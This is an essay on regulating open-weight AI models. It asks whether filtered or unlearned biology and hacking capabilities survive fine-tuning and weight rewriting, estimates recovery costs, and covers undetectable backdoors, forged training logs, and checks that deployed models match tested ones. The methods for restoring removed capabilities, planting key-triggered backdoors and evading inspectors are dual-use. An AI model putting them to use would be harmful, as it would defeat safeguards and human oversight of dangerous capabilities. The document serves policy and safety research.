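OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking, using its best internal methods. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, it still scored below o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High", except on one test, where it led by a point. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's R1.

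The hacking version barely improved after training on 264 competition puzzles, and its gain on harder, professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably could not.

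Most of the failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Models have become much better at these things since 2025. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay on releasing models by the AI company Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. The same specialist training might therefore achieve much more with a stronger model than it did with gpt-oss.

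OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, but Wallace and colleagues, who ran the company's study, did not try resuming pretraining with those documents put back. They acknowledge that this might have restored more knowledge than their methods did. The omission is a gap in the study as a test of removal, because resuming pretraining in this way is the most obvious attack for a regulator to try on a filtered model.

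### Documents and tools

A model can also recover removed knowledge without any change to its weights if someone gives it a document containing that knowledge, as happened with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues note that developers now routinely connect models to web search tools, and that nobody has found a defence against this kind of recovery that also survives tampering.

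OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser because it had previously found that browsing substantially improves models' results in biology. The browser made little difference in hacking. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4%.

A recovery test should give the same documents and tools to the treated model and the unfiltered reference model. If the treated model then does just as well, an attacker only needs to find the documents to get around the removal. If it still does worse, the missing background knowledge matters. Casper and colleagues expect it to have some effect, since human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

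The tester must also stop the model from looking up the answers. Before testing, OpenAI listed and blocked websites that published solutions to its hacking puzzles. For biology, it commissioned questions with no published answers. Experts with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that do not appear online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other experts took a shorter version to provide a human score. A government could commission similar questions for each capability it wanted to restrict, but it would have to keep them secret and replace them as they leaked.

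### Abilities built on the removed knowledge

Training on a set of documents can teach a model more than their contents. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. After unlearning, the model fails the problems in that collection. But if the solutions also taught it a general way of reasoning, it may still solve thousands of other hard problems that it could not have solved without that training. Yoon and colleagues call this remaining ability a derived capability.

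A model that has read many accounts of past break-ins may likewise learn how attackers move from one weakness to the next, and keep that skill after losing the details of every case. A quiz on those cases would not detect the skill. The tester needs new tasks, such as an unfamiliar network to break into, and should run them before and after tampering. If the treated model scores high, the tester can compare it with the retrained reference. If the reference fails the same tasks, the treated model probably still benefits from the removed documents, and the developer should try a deeper removal. If the reference succeeds, the model can learn the skill from the remaining data, and further work on those documents will not remove it.

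### Which developers report such tests

Few developers publish tests of whether tampering can restore a removed capability. Casper and colleagues identified the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose open-weight model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. Six described at least briefly how they had selected training data for safety, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, though the others may have run them without saying so.

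In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise DeepSeek and Alibaba for publishing models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting a comparable evaluation. They also criticise OpenAI for judging its own model by internal standards, with no outside oversight. A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, describes an industry-wide imbalance in which public leaderboards rank a new model's intelligence, speed and price within hours, while developers measure safety privately and need not publish the results.

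At least one later release has added a tampering test. Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, on July 15, 2026. Before that, it fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested the altered versions on biology, chemistry, nuclear and hacking tasks. The company concluded that they offered no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

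As Thinking Machines describes it, the test was much narrower than OpenAI's. The company removed the model's refusals but did not train it further in biology or hacking. Neither the essay nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the altered versions, so outsiders have to trust the company's conclusion. The company also compared Inkling with models people could already download, which would not satisfy an order to remove a capability altogether.

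### What recovery might cost on a large model

DETER provides a rough way to estimate the compute needed for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 tokens for each of its 1.03 billion parameters, or 20.6 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% as many, undid the suppression. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^16 operations. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish that in roughly half a minute.

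Suppose that the same share held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in several of the laws and drafts. This is an assumption, and no experiment has tested it at anything like that size. Recovery would then take 10^22 operations:

10^22 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7,000 hours

If we also assume that a chip rents for $3 an hour, the job would cost about $21,000. Such a model would not fit on one chip. The full version of Inkling, which is probably about the right size, needs 16 Nvidia H200 chips just to run. Sixteen chips would take about 18 days, if they had enough memory for training.

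The same calculation gives very different answers for other experiments:

| Experiment | Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | Chip-hours at 10^26 operations | Cost at $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering alone, in the DETER study | 0.0005% | 340 | $1,000 |
| DETER | 0.01% | 7,000 | $21,000 |
| Filtering alone, in *Deep Ignorance* | At least 0.055% | At least 38,000 | At least $115,000 |

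The *Deep Ignorance* figures are minimums, because the attack ended before the knowledge returned. Even these minimums are more than 100 times the DETER study's figures for filtering alone, probably in large part because one study used exam questions and the other measured how well models predicted medical papers. The choice of test can therefore affect the estimate more than the choice of removal method, which gives developers an incentive to argue for a favourable test.

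The assumption of a constant share is also less reliable for some methods than for others. It held fairly well for DETER, where the share ranged from 0.010% to 0.017% across the four model sizes with no clear trend. For filtering alone, the number of tokens needed stayed at around 0.1 million while the models grew ninefold, so the share fell to about a twelfth. If the same number of tokens were enough for a model trained with 10^26 operations, undoing the filter would take less than half an hour of chip time and cost about a dollar.

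An attacker needs specialist text as well as computing. A model trained with 10^26 operations in the same proportions as DETER's would have been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and 0.01% of that is 1.8 billion tokens of specialist text. There is easily that much text on medicine, but there may not be that much on making a particular pathogen more dangerous, and the attacker would then have to repeat a small collection many times or write more. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers. They estimate that the computing for attacks like those in *Deep Ignorance* may cost only tens of dollars.

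Attackers and testers also pay for failed attempts. Repeating TamperBench's search on a model of this size, with 40 trials of each of nine kinds of tampering, would take 360 attempts and cost about $7.5 million at $21,000 each. That is under 4% of the roughly $210 million that the original training would cost at the same rental price, so a large developer could afford it, though a university could not.

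### What minimum a mandate could set

A minimum recovery cost should depend on whom the government wants to stop. A $21,000 cost would discourage a curious teenager but not a criminal gang, and anyone who restores an open-weight model can post the result for everyone else. So the minimum for published weights should exceed what a well-funded group would spend. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. At $3 an hour, that buys about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly 50 times what undoing DETER would take in this example. *Deep Ignorance* might be harder to undo, but nobody has pushed the attack far enough to find out.

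A minimum of $1 million would therefore stop a developer from publishing a model of this size until it could show a much more durable removal than DETER's. A government might accept that restriction to prevent help with biological weapons. The restriction would be harder to justify for hacking, because many defenders rely on the same skills, and it would achieve little if a comparable open-weight model were due within months.

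Regulators should probably avoid setting the minimum effort needed to recover a capability in dollars. Chips get cheaper, so a removal that costs $1 million to undo this year may cost half as much in a few years. A minimum number of operations would be easier to check, though attackers will also find ways to use fewer operations. Either way, the rule should name the tests, the documents and tools available to the model, and the amount of specialist data the tester may use. Officials should review all of these regularly.

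A hosted model could have a lower minimum recovery cost. Outsiders can tamper with the model only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer sells one, and Thinking Machines points out that the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. The recovery cost then matters mainly if somebody steals the weights. It doesn't protect against the developer, which already has the weights and can easily afford $1 million.

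## Why passing a test does not guarantee permanence

A tampering test can show the most that restoring a capability would cost, but regulators enforcing a minimum recovery cost need to know the least it would cost. If a tester fails to restore the capability, someone else may still succeed with another method. A guarantee would have to cover every method open to an attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet.

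Making more test attempts gives only limited assurance that a capability cannot be restored. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 120 chance of restoring it. A tester who makes 360 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing them all fail, because (119/120)^360 ≈ 0.05. If that happens, another group that makes 360 attempts still has about a 95% chance of at least one success, even with no better methods. If the weights are public, one success is enough to defeat the limit.

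A proof would be better than this kind of sampling. An inspector would measure some property of the released model, and a proof based on that measurement would rule out a quick recovery by any permitted method. The most natural property to measure is how much information about the forbidden subject the model still contains.

### Information and recovery time

If a model contains no information about making pathogens, an attacker seemingly has to teach it everything from the beginning, which ought to be slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this does not follow. They define recovery time as

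τ = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

where L(t) is the model's average error on the attacker's examples after t training updates, and ε is the error at which the attacker is satisfied. A guarantee is a number, calculated from the released model, that no permitted attack can beat.

One example uses a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its answer to every question. The model trains on ten questions. Nine are harmless and have the correct answer 0. A coin toss decides whether the correct answer to the harmful one is +1 or −1. The weight starts at 0, and each training step of size 0.5 moves it halfway to the correct answer.

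If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine harmless examples halve the weight nine times, leaving about +0.001 or −0.001. In both cases the sign of the weight reveals the coin toss, so both models contain exactly one bit of information about it.

An attacker now fine-tunes the model on the harmful example with a step of 0.1, which reduces the distance to the correct answer by a tenth each time. The error is half the squared distance, so every update multiplies it by 0.9², or 0.81. The number of updates needed to reach an error of 0.01 is therefore

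τ = ln(L(0) ÷ 0.01) ÷ −ln(0.81), rounded up

| Harmful example | Size of the weight at release | Information about the coin toss | Error at release | Updates to reach 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 |
| Seen first | 0.00098 | 1 bit | 0.499 | 19 |
| Never seen | 0 | None | 0.5 | 19 |

Recovery takes 19 updates if the model saw the harmful example first and 12 if it saw it last, although the model retains the same information in both cases. A model that never saw the example takes as long to fine-tune as one that saw it first, so an inspector could not use a recovery test to determine whether the developer had left the material out. The retained information is exactly the same only if nobody rounds the weight, since rounding 0.00098 to zero would erase its sign.

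The order of training also matters in real language models. Rosati and colleagues moved a block of training on news articles to different points in the training of Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model. Fine-tuning tended to restore the skill faster when the block came later. They did not measure the information in those models.

Another example in the same paper shows that a model with no relevant information can recover in one update. The model receives +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight a, and should return the number it received. At release a is 0, so the answer is always 0 and reveals nothing about the input. The error is ½(a − 1)², and a single update of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct. A lack of information in the model therefore cannot guarantee that recovery will take more than one update.

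Recovery is quick because the input already supplies everything the task needs. A language model that has lost virology but kept the rest of molecular biology may also have much of what it needs to relearn virology, though a model with one weight can't be used to measure how much. Rosati and colleagues still think that filtering and unlearning can slow attacks. Guaranteeing a slowdown would require proving a limit on the progress an attacker can make throughout the attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports fundamental limits on one way of slowing attackers and suggests looking instead at cryptography and changes to how models are built.

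### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every possible input, yet one may learn faster than the other during fine-tuning. An attacker who can easily convert a model into a faster-learning equivalent will do so, and a guarantee must also hold for that version.

Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose resistance to fine-tuning had been the best evidence that filtering lasts. They rewrote the filtered model into an equivalent one without any training or data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,173 questions from the biology exam and set aside another 100 for testing.

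| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model erased its disadvantage on the training questions. The opposite rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. A tester who used one fixed fine-tuning method could therefore have given the better rating to the model trained on all the dangerous material.

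Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers allow for rewriting. Their results on the held-out questions support a weaker conclusion. The rewriting closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, or about nine answers out of 100. They ran each attack three times, on one pair of models, and stopped after 293 updates. They also used the most basic form of fine-tuning and acknowledge that other forms need separate analysis.

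The choice of exam is another weakness, because Rosati and colleagues appear to have used all 1,273 questions, including those O'Brien and colleagues had discarded as guessable. Without the rewriting, the filtered model did no better on the held-out questions than the 46% earned by always picking the longest answer, so the models may have partly learned how to spot the right option.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer attack, using scientific papers instead of exam questions. Nobody has reported repeating that attack on a rewritten model, so the new experiment gives reason to doubt their result but does not refute it. The experiment does show that how fast a model relearns at first depends partly on the form in which a tester receives the weights. The same doubt applies to DETER, because Glarou and Jaggi tested it against an attacker who varies only the speed and schedule of fine-tuning.

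In one experiment, rewriting a model also made unlearning faster to undo. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to lose its ability to recognise two categories of news. Fine-tuning restored the ability in 280 updates, or in 25 if they first rewrote the model without changing any of its answers. They ran the experiment only once.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. That autumn, Kyle O'Brien (2026), one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". O'Brien was concerned that companies treat filtering as a robust solution despite the weaknesses the paper had found. The post does not discuss the rewriting experiment.

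### Why the weights cannot prove what a developer removed

A government might ask the developer only to prove that it removed certain material, not to guarantee that the material can't be recovered. Research on data deletion, which privacy law sometimes requires, suggests that the finished model cannot supply this proof. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training on different data can produce the same weights. A developer could therefore leave a model unchanged and correctly claim that training without the deleted data might have produced it.

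A detailed log of the training does not solve the problem. During training, the computer averages the changes suggested by a batch of examples and applies the average to the weights. Many batches have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer could go through the log and replace each batch that contained the forbidden example with a harmless batch that would have had almost the same effect. An inspector who repeats the calculations would find that they match. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They show why large batches make it easier with the inequality

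P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

Here g is the update from a random batch, μ is the average update across all the data, σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary, b is the number of examples in a batch, and ε is a chosen distance. The left side is the probability that a batch's update lies at least ε from the average. Doubling the batch size halves the upper limit on this probability, so large batches tend to give nearly the same update.

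The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Training averages over batches, as it does for nearly all large models.
- The forbidden examples and their replacements come from the same source of data.
- The developer can choose the batch size and collect as much extra data as it likes.
- The inspector accepts small mismatches, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips.

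Even then, the proof shows that suitable replacements exist but not how to find them. Thudi and colleagues did find some for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. When they removed one example at a time and used batches of 1,000, they got mismatches of around one part in a million.

Removing a single example is much easier to fake than removing a subject. If a government orders a developer to leave out virology, the replacement batches have to come from other subjects, so the proof does not apply because it assumes a common source.

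Later researchers also doubt that forgers would escape notice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing methods leave mismatches that an inspector can easily detect, but calls for research into other methods. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that under certain conditions the set of examples that can imitate a given training step is tiny, and shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2). Here ε is now the permitted mismatch, d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, this factor is 10^−20. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical checks on the batches might expose.

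These checks require access to the training data and the log, so they support Thudi and colleagues' main conclusion that an inspector has to examine the process as well as the result. Thudi and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a particular calculation on particular data, along with controls on where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes such a proof for unlearning, designed to resist forged batches. Thudi and colleagues expect such checks to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could run them instead.

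An order worded in terms of capability avoids part of the difficulty, because a tester can at least try to elicit the capability from the weights. But even proof that a model never saw the forbidden material would not make the removal permanent. In an example from Rosati and colleagues, a model with no information about a task learned it in a single update.

### Behaviour that no practical test can find

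A developer may also deliberately hide something in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The model works well on every test, but the company has built in a backdoor. Anyone who buys the secret key can guarantee approval by making a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

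"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, for inspectors with different levels of access. The first applies when the inspector can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In that case, a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by using digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature.

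The other result applies to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The developer uses the prescribed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that start training.

Both proofs assume that the inspector has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proof for the signature method assumes that nobody can forge signatures. The proof for the simple models assumes that nobody can efficiently solve some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding patterns hidden in random data.

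Modern language models are far more complicated than the models in the second result, and writing a working attack is far more complicated than changing a yes to a no, so Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that a developer could hide an entire hacking capability from an inspector who has the weights. Their work does show that there is no general guarantee that testing will find whatever a developer has hidden. If a developer did hide a capability behind a key, anyone with the key could recover it with almost no effort, regardless of the test results.

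Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can also survive further training. They suggest adding random noise to each input, which could disrupt the backdoor's trigger, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. They also suggest checking the training itself, with the inspector supplying the random numbers. This works best if the developer only rents out computers, and is much harder if the developer also chooses how to train the model, as every leading AI company does.

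### How a test result ages

A published model's weights stay the same, but attacking them gets easier as fine-tuning becomes cheaper and researchers discover better attacks. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and the rewriting experiment followed 14 months later.

O'Brien's post describes another way a result can become outdated. In 2025 *Deep Ignorance* played down the risk that somebody would give a filtered model the missing documents. O'Brien now regards this as a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who already knew how to program, was getting "tremendous uplift" from Claude models that ran experiments around the clock. A filtered model that can work through many papers and plan the next experiment is more dangerous than one that can only summarise them.

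Better models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. An AI agent that can run a safety researcher's experiments can probably run many fine-tuning attempts for somebody who has never trained a model. If specialist text is scarce, a stronger model could help write more. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will stop working as capabilities improve.

### Expiry dates and retests

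A regulator could allow for this by giving each test result an expiry date. Let C be the recovery cost measured at release, M the minimum that the rule requires, and h the time in which the cost of an attack halves. The result then remains valid for

T = h × log₂(C ÷ M)

If the measured cost of an attack is $8 million and the minimum is $1 million, the result lasts until the cost has halved three times. That takes three years if the cost halves every year, or 18 months if it halves every six months. The regulator should treat this as the longest possible period, because the tester may have missed a cheaper attack, in which case the true cost was below $8 million from the start.

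An expiry date accounts for gradual change, but a discovery can make a test result obsolete before that date. In the small news model, the rewriting cut recovery from 280 updates to 25, an elevenfold reduction. A similar reduction here would bring the cost from $8 million to about $700,000 in one day, well below the minimum. The rule would therefore also need to require a retest when somebody publishes a substantially better attack or a new tool makes existing attacks much easier. The retest should include the new attack, since repeating the old tests would mostly produce the old result.

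If a hosted model fails a retest, the developer can still withdraw or replace it. An expiry date would also make the developer responsible for showing that the removal still works, so officials would not have to discover a failure themselves.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that later fails a retest, so the removal needs a large enough safety margin before publication. If costs halved every year, undoing the removal would have to cost $32 million at release to still cost $1 million five years later. That is about 1,500 times the rough estimate of $21,000 for DETER on a model trained with 10^26 operations. If costs halved every six months, the figure would be about $1 billion. No removal method could meet that requirement, because training such a model from scratch would cost only about $210 million at the same rental prices.

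Retesting published models would still be useful. If a model failed a retest, hospitals, laboratories and network defenders would know that the capability may be available again, and the regulator would have reason to demand a larger margin from the next model.

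## Checking that the released model is the one that was tested

After an agency tests a set of weights, it also needs to know that the public is using those weights. A developer could publish a different file, answer users with a different model, or serve the tested weights with weaker safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, share weights, so an agency could not tell them apart by checking the weights alone.

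Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discussed "gpt-5-thinking", while customers requested dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report did not explain how these names corresponded. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that this version was answering them. Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, so a regulator with legal powers could learn more.

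### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is the simplest way to link a tested model to a released one. It is a short code, often 64 characters long, that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and with a sound method nobody can find two files with the same code. The code does not reveal the weights, so a developer can publish it even for a secret model. Cryptographers call the published code a commitment, because the developer can't later pass off another file as the original.

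Suppose a developer plans to publish a model the size of Inkling, with 975 billion weights stored in two bytes each:

1. The developer gives the agency the files, which are 1.95 terabytes of weights and some small files that control how the model reads and formats text.
2. The agency calculates a fingerprint for each file, tests the model using those same files, and publishes a signed list of the fingerprints.
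3. On release day, anyone can download the files and repeat the calculation. At one gigabyte a second, this takes just over half an hour.

If every fingerprint matches, the published model is exactly the one the agency tested. The check takes almost no resources and doesn't require trusting the developer.

The fingerprint check can also fail for innocent reasons. Companies that host open-weight models often round the weights, which changes the fingerprint. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves each model. The agency could add common rounded versions to its list, but it would have to test them too, since rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

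Users of a hosted model have no file to check. Replicate, a hosting company, labels every version with a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that other companies could do the same. But a customer who sees only the model's answers still has to trust the host to run the version it names.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can provide evidence of what a remote computer is running. They create an enclave, a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip reports which software the enclave has loaded and signs the report with a key that never leaves the chip.

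Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test to a public service:

1. An enclave starts up, and the developer and the tester each check its signed report against the software they expect.
2. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave fingerprints both, runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the fingerprints to the score.
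4. Another enclave serves the public. It reads that record, refuses to load weights with a different fingerprint, and signs each answer.

The method hides the test from the developer and the weights from the tester. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to four bits, on general-purpose processors because the Amazon enclaves it used did not include AI chips. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the unrounded model on an ordinary AI chip.

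Newer AI chips have their own secure mode, which removes most of this slowdown. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured a loss of under 3% in total output on one Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a 229-billion-parameter model on newer chips and measured a loss of about 1.5% with four chips and 3% with eight. With unadapted standard software, the loss was 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not check whether the protection holds.

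The protection matters more to a regulator than to most customers, who usually buy secure hardware because they distrust the cloud provider. The regulator distrusts the developer, who may own the building and have years to work on the machines. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that nobody has to rely on any one of them. That makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in any of the products could then expose the weights.

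Large models run on several linked chips, and attestation for these systems is incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, a customer cannot yet obtain attestation of the software that manages the links or of the routes it sets up. Few customers can use attestation at all today. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers it to customers who reach models through an API.

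### A hosted model that changes every week

A developer may change a hosted service's filters, instructions or software far more often than its weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes one attestation covering the weights, the filtering policies, the settings for choosing words, the serving software and the time. An agency could keep a signed list of approved combinations in a public log that nobody can secretly edit, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggests for a system that scores grant applications.

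A month of such a log might look like this, with each fingerprint shortened to four characters:

| Week | Weights | Filters | Instructions and software | What the agency does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7c1e | 52ab | 90d4 | Runs the full set of tests |
| 2 | 7c1e | b618 | 90d4 | Tries to get past the new filters |
| 3 | 7c1e | b618 | e3f0 | Reviews the software and runs a short test |
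| 4 | 2d9f | b618 | e3f0 | Repeats the recovery test |

In week 4, an inspector connects to the service as an ordinary customer and sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints of everything the enclave is running. Because the number is in the report, the inspector knows the report is new. If the report contains the fingerprint 2d9f before the agency has approved those weights, the developer has released an untested model. If it contains 7c1e, that machine is still running the version from week 3. The inspector can't tell from the report what the developer's other machines are doing.

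Frequent retesting also creates more chances for error. If each test has a 1% chance of passing an update that should fail, a developer that submits a bad update every week has a 41% chance of getting at least one approved within a year (1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41). *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to divide a fixed allowance for error among successive updates, so that one guarantee covers the whole series. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the agency would have to cut the risk in each weekly test to about 0.02%.

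### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, and converts the calculation into a set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. Checking every equation would take too long, so the proof lets a customer test them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The customer needs the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, but not the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

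The same method can certify a test result. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved that a model with secret but fixed weights had achieved a stated score on a public test. Slow proving was the obstacle at the time, and one system from 2024 needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

Proofs are now much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that hides the model's weights (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for smaller models that covers longer texts.

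| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

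The two slowdowns are not directly comparable because the teams used different baselines. Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and covers every token of the reply, including the random choices. FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, and its option to check a whole reply uses a looser standard. But Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, which rules Sable out for a closed model with many users.

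Both systems prove statements about a modified version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary AI chips round their results and the rounding can vary with how busy the machine is. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. In Solberg's tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time, and it scored 1.4 points lower on a general exam. So a regulator would have to test the whole-number version, and the developer would have to serve it to the public.

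Anthropic says FlashProve's possible users include regulators that allow only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services, and few companies would accept a 72-fold increase in computing. Spot checks are more realistic. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the developer's computing, and the agency would have to pick the replies after the developer had sent them. If 1% of replies came from an unapproved model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer used the unapproved model for only one reply in a million, to serve a favoured customer with no reason to complain, the same checks would have a 0.03% chance.

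Proofs that require less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to all the intermediate results. A verifier then checks a few along a random path from the answer back to the question. This takes milliseconds, and it worked on Llama-2-7B. But the guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the promised model, so it may not cover a copy with one forbidden ability restored, which could answer most questions almost as the original does.

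### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An agency that holds its own copy of the tested model can also compare the two sets of answers, without any help from the developer. A single answer proves little because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore collect many answers from each source and calculate

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

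The tester compares the reference copy's answers (P) with the service's (Q) by calculating D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2S(P,Q), where S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should agree as often as answers from the same source, so D should be close to zero. If answers from the same source agree at 6 positions on average and answers from different sources at 5, then D = 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. To see whether this could be chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 2 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

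With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models, for less than $1 each. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning a model to restore a forbidden ability might therefore detectably change its answers on unrelated subjects.

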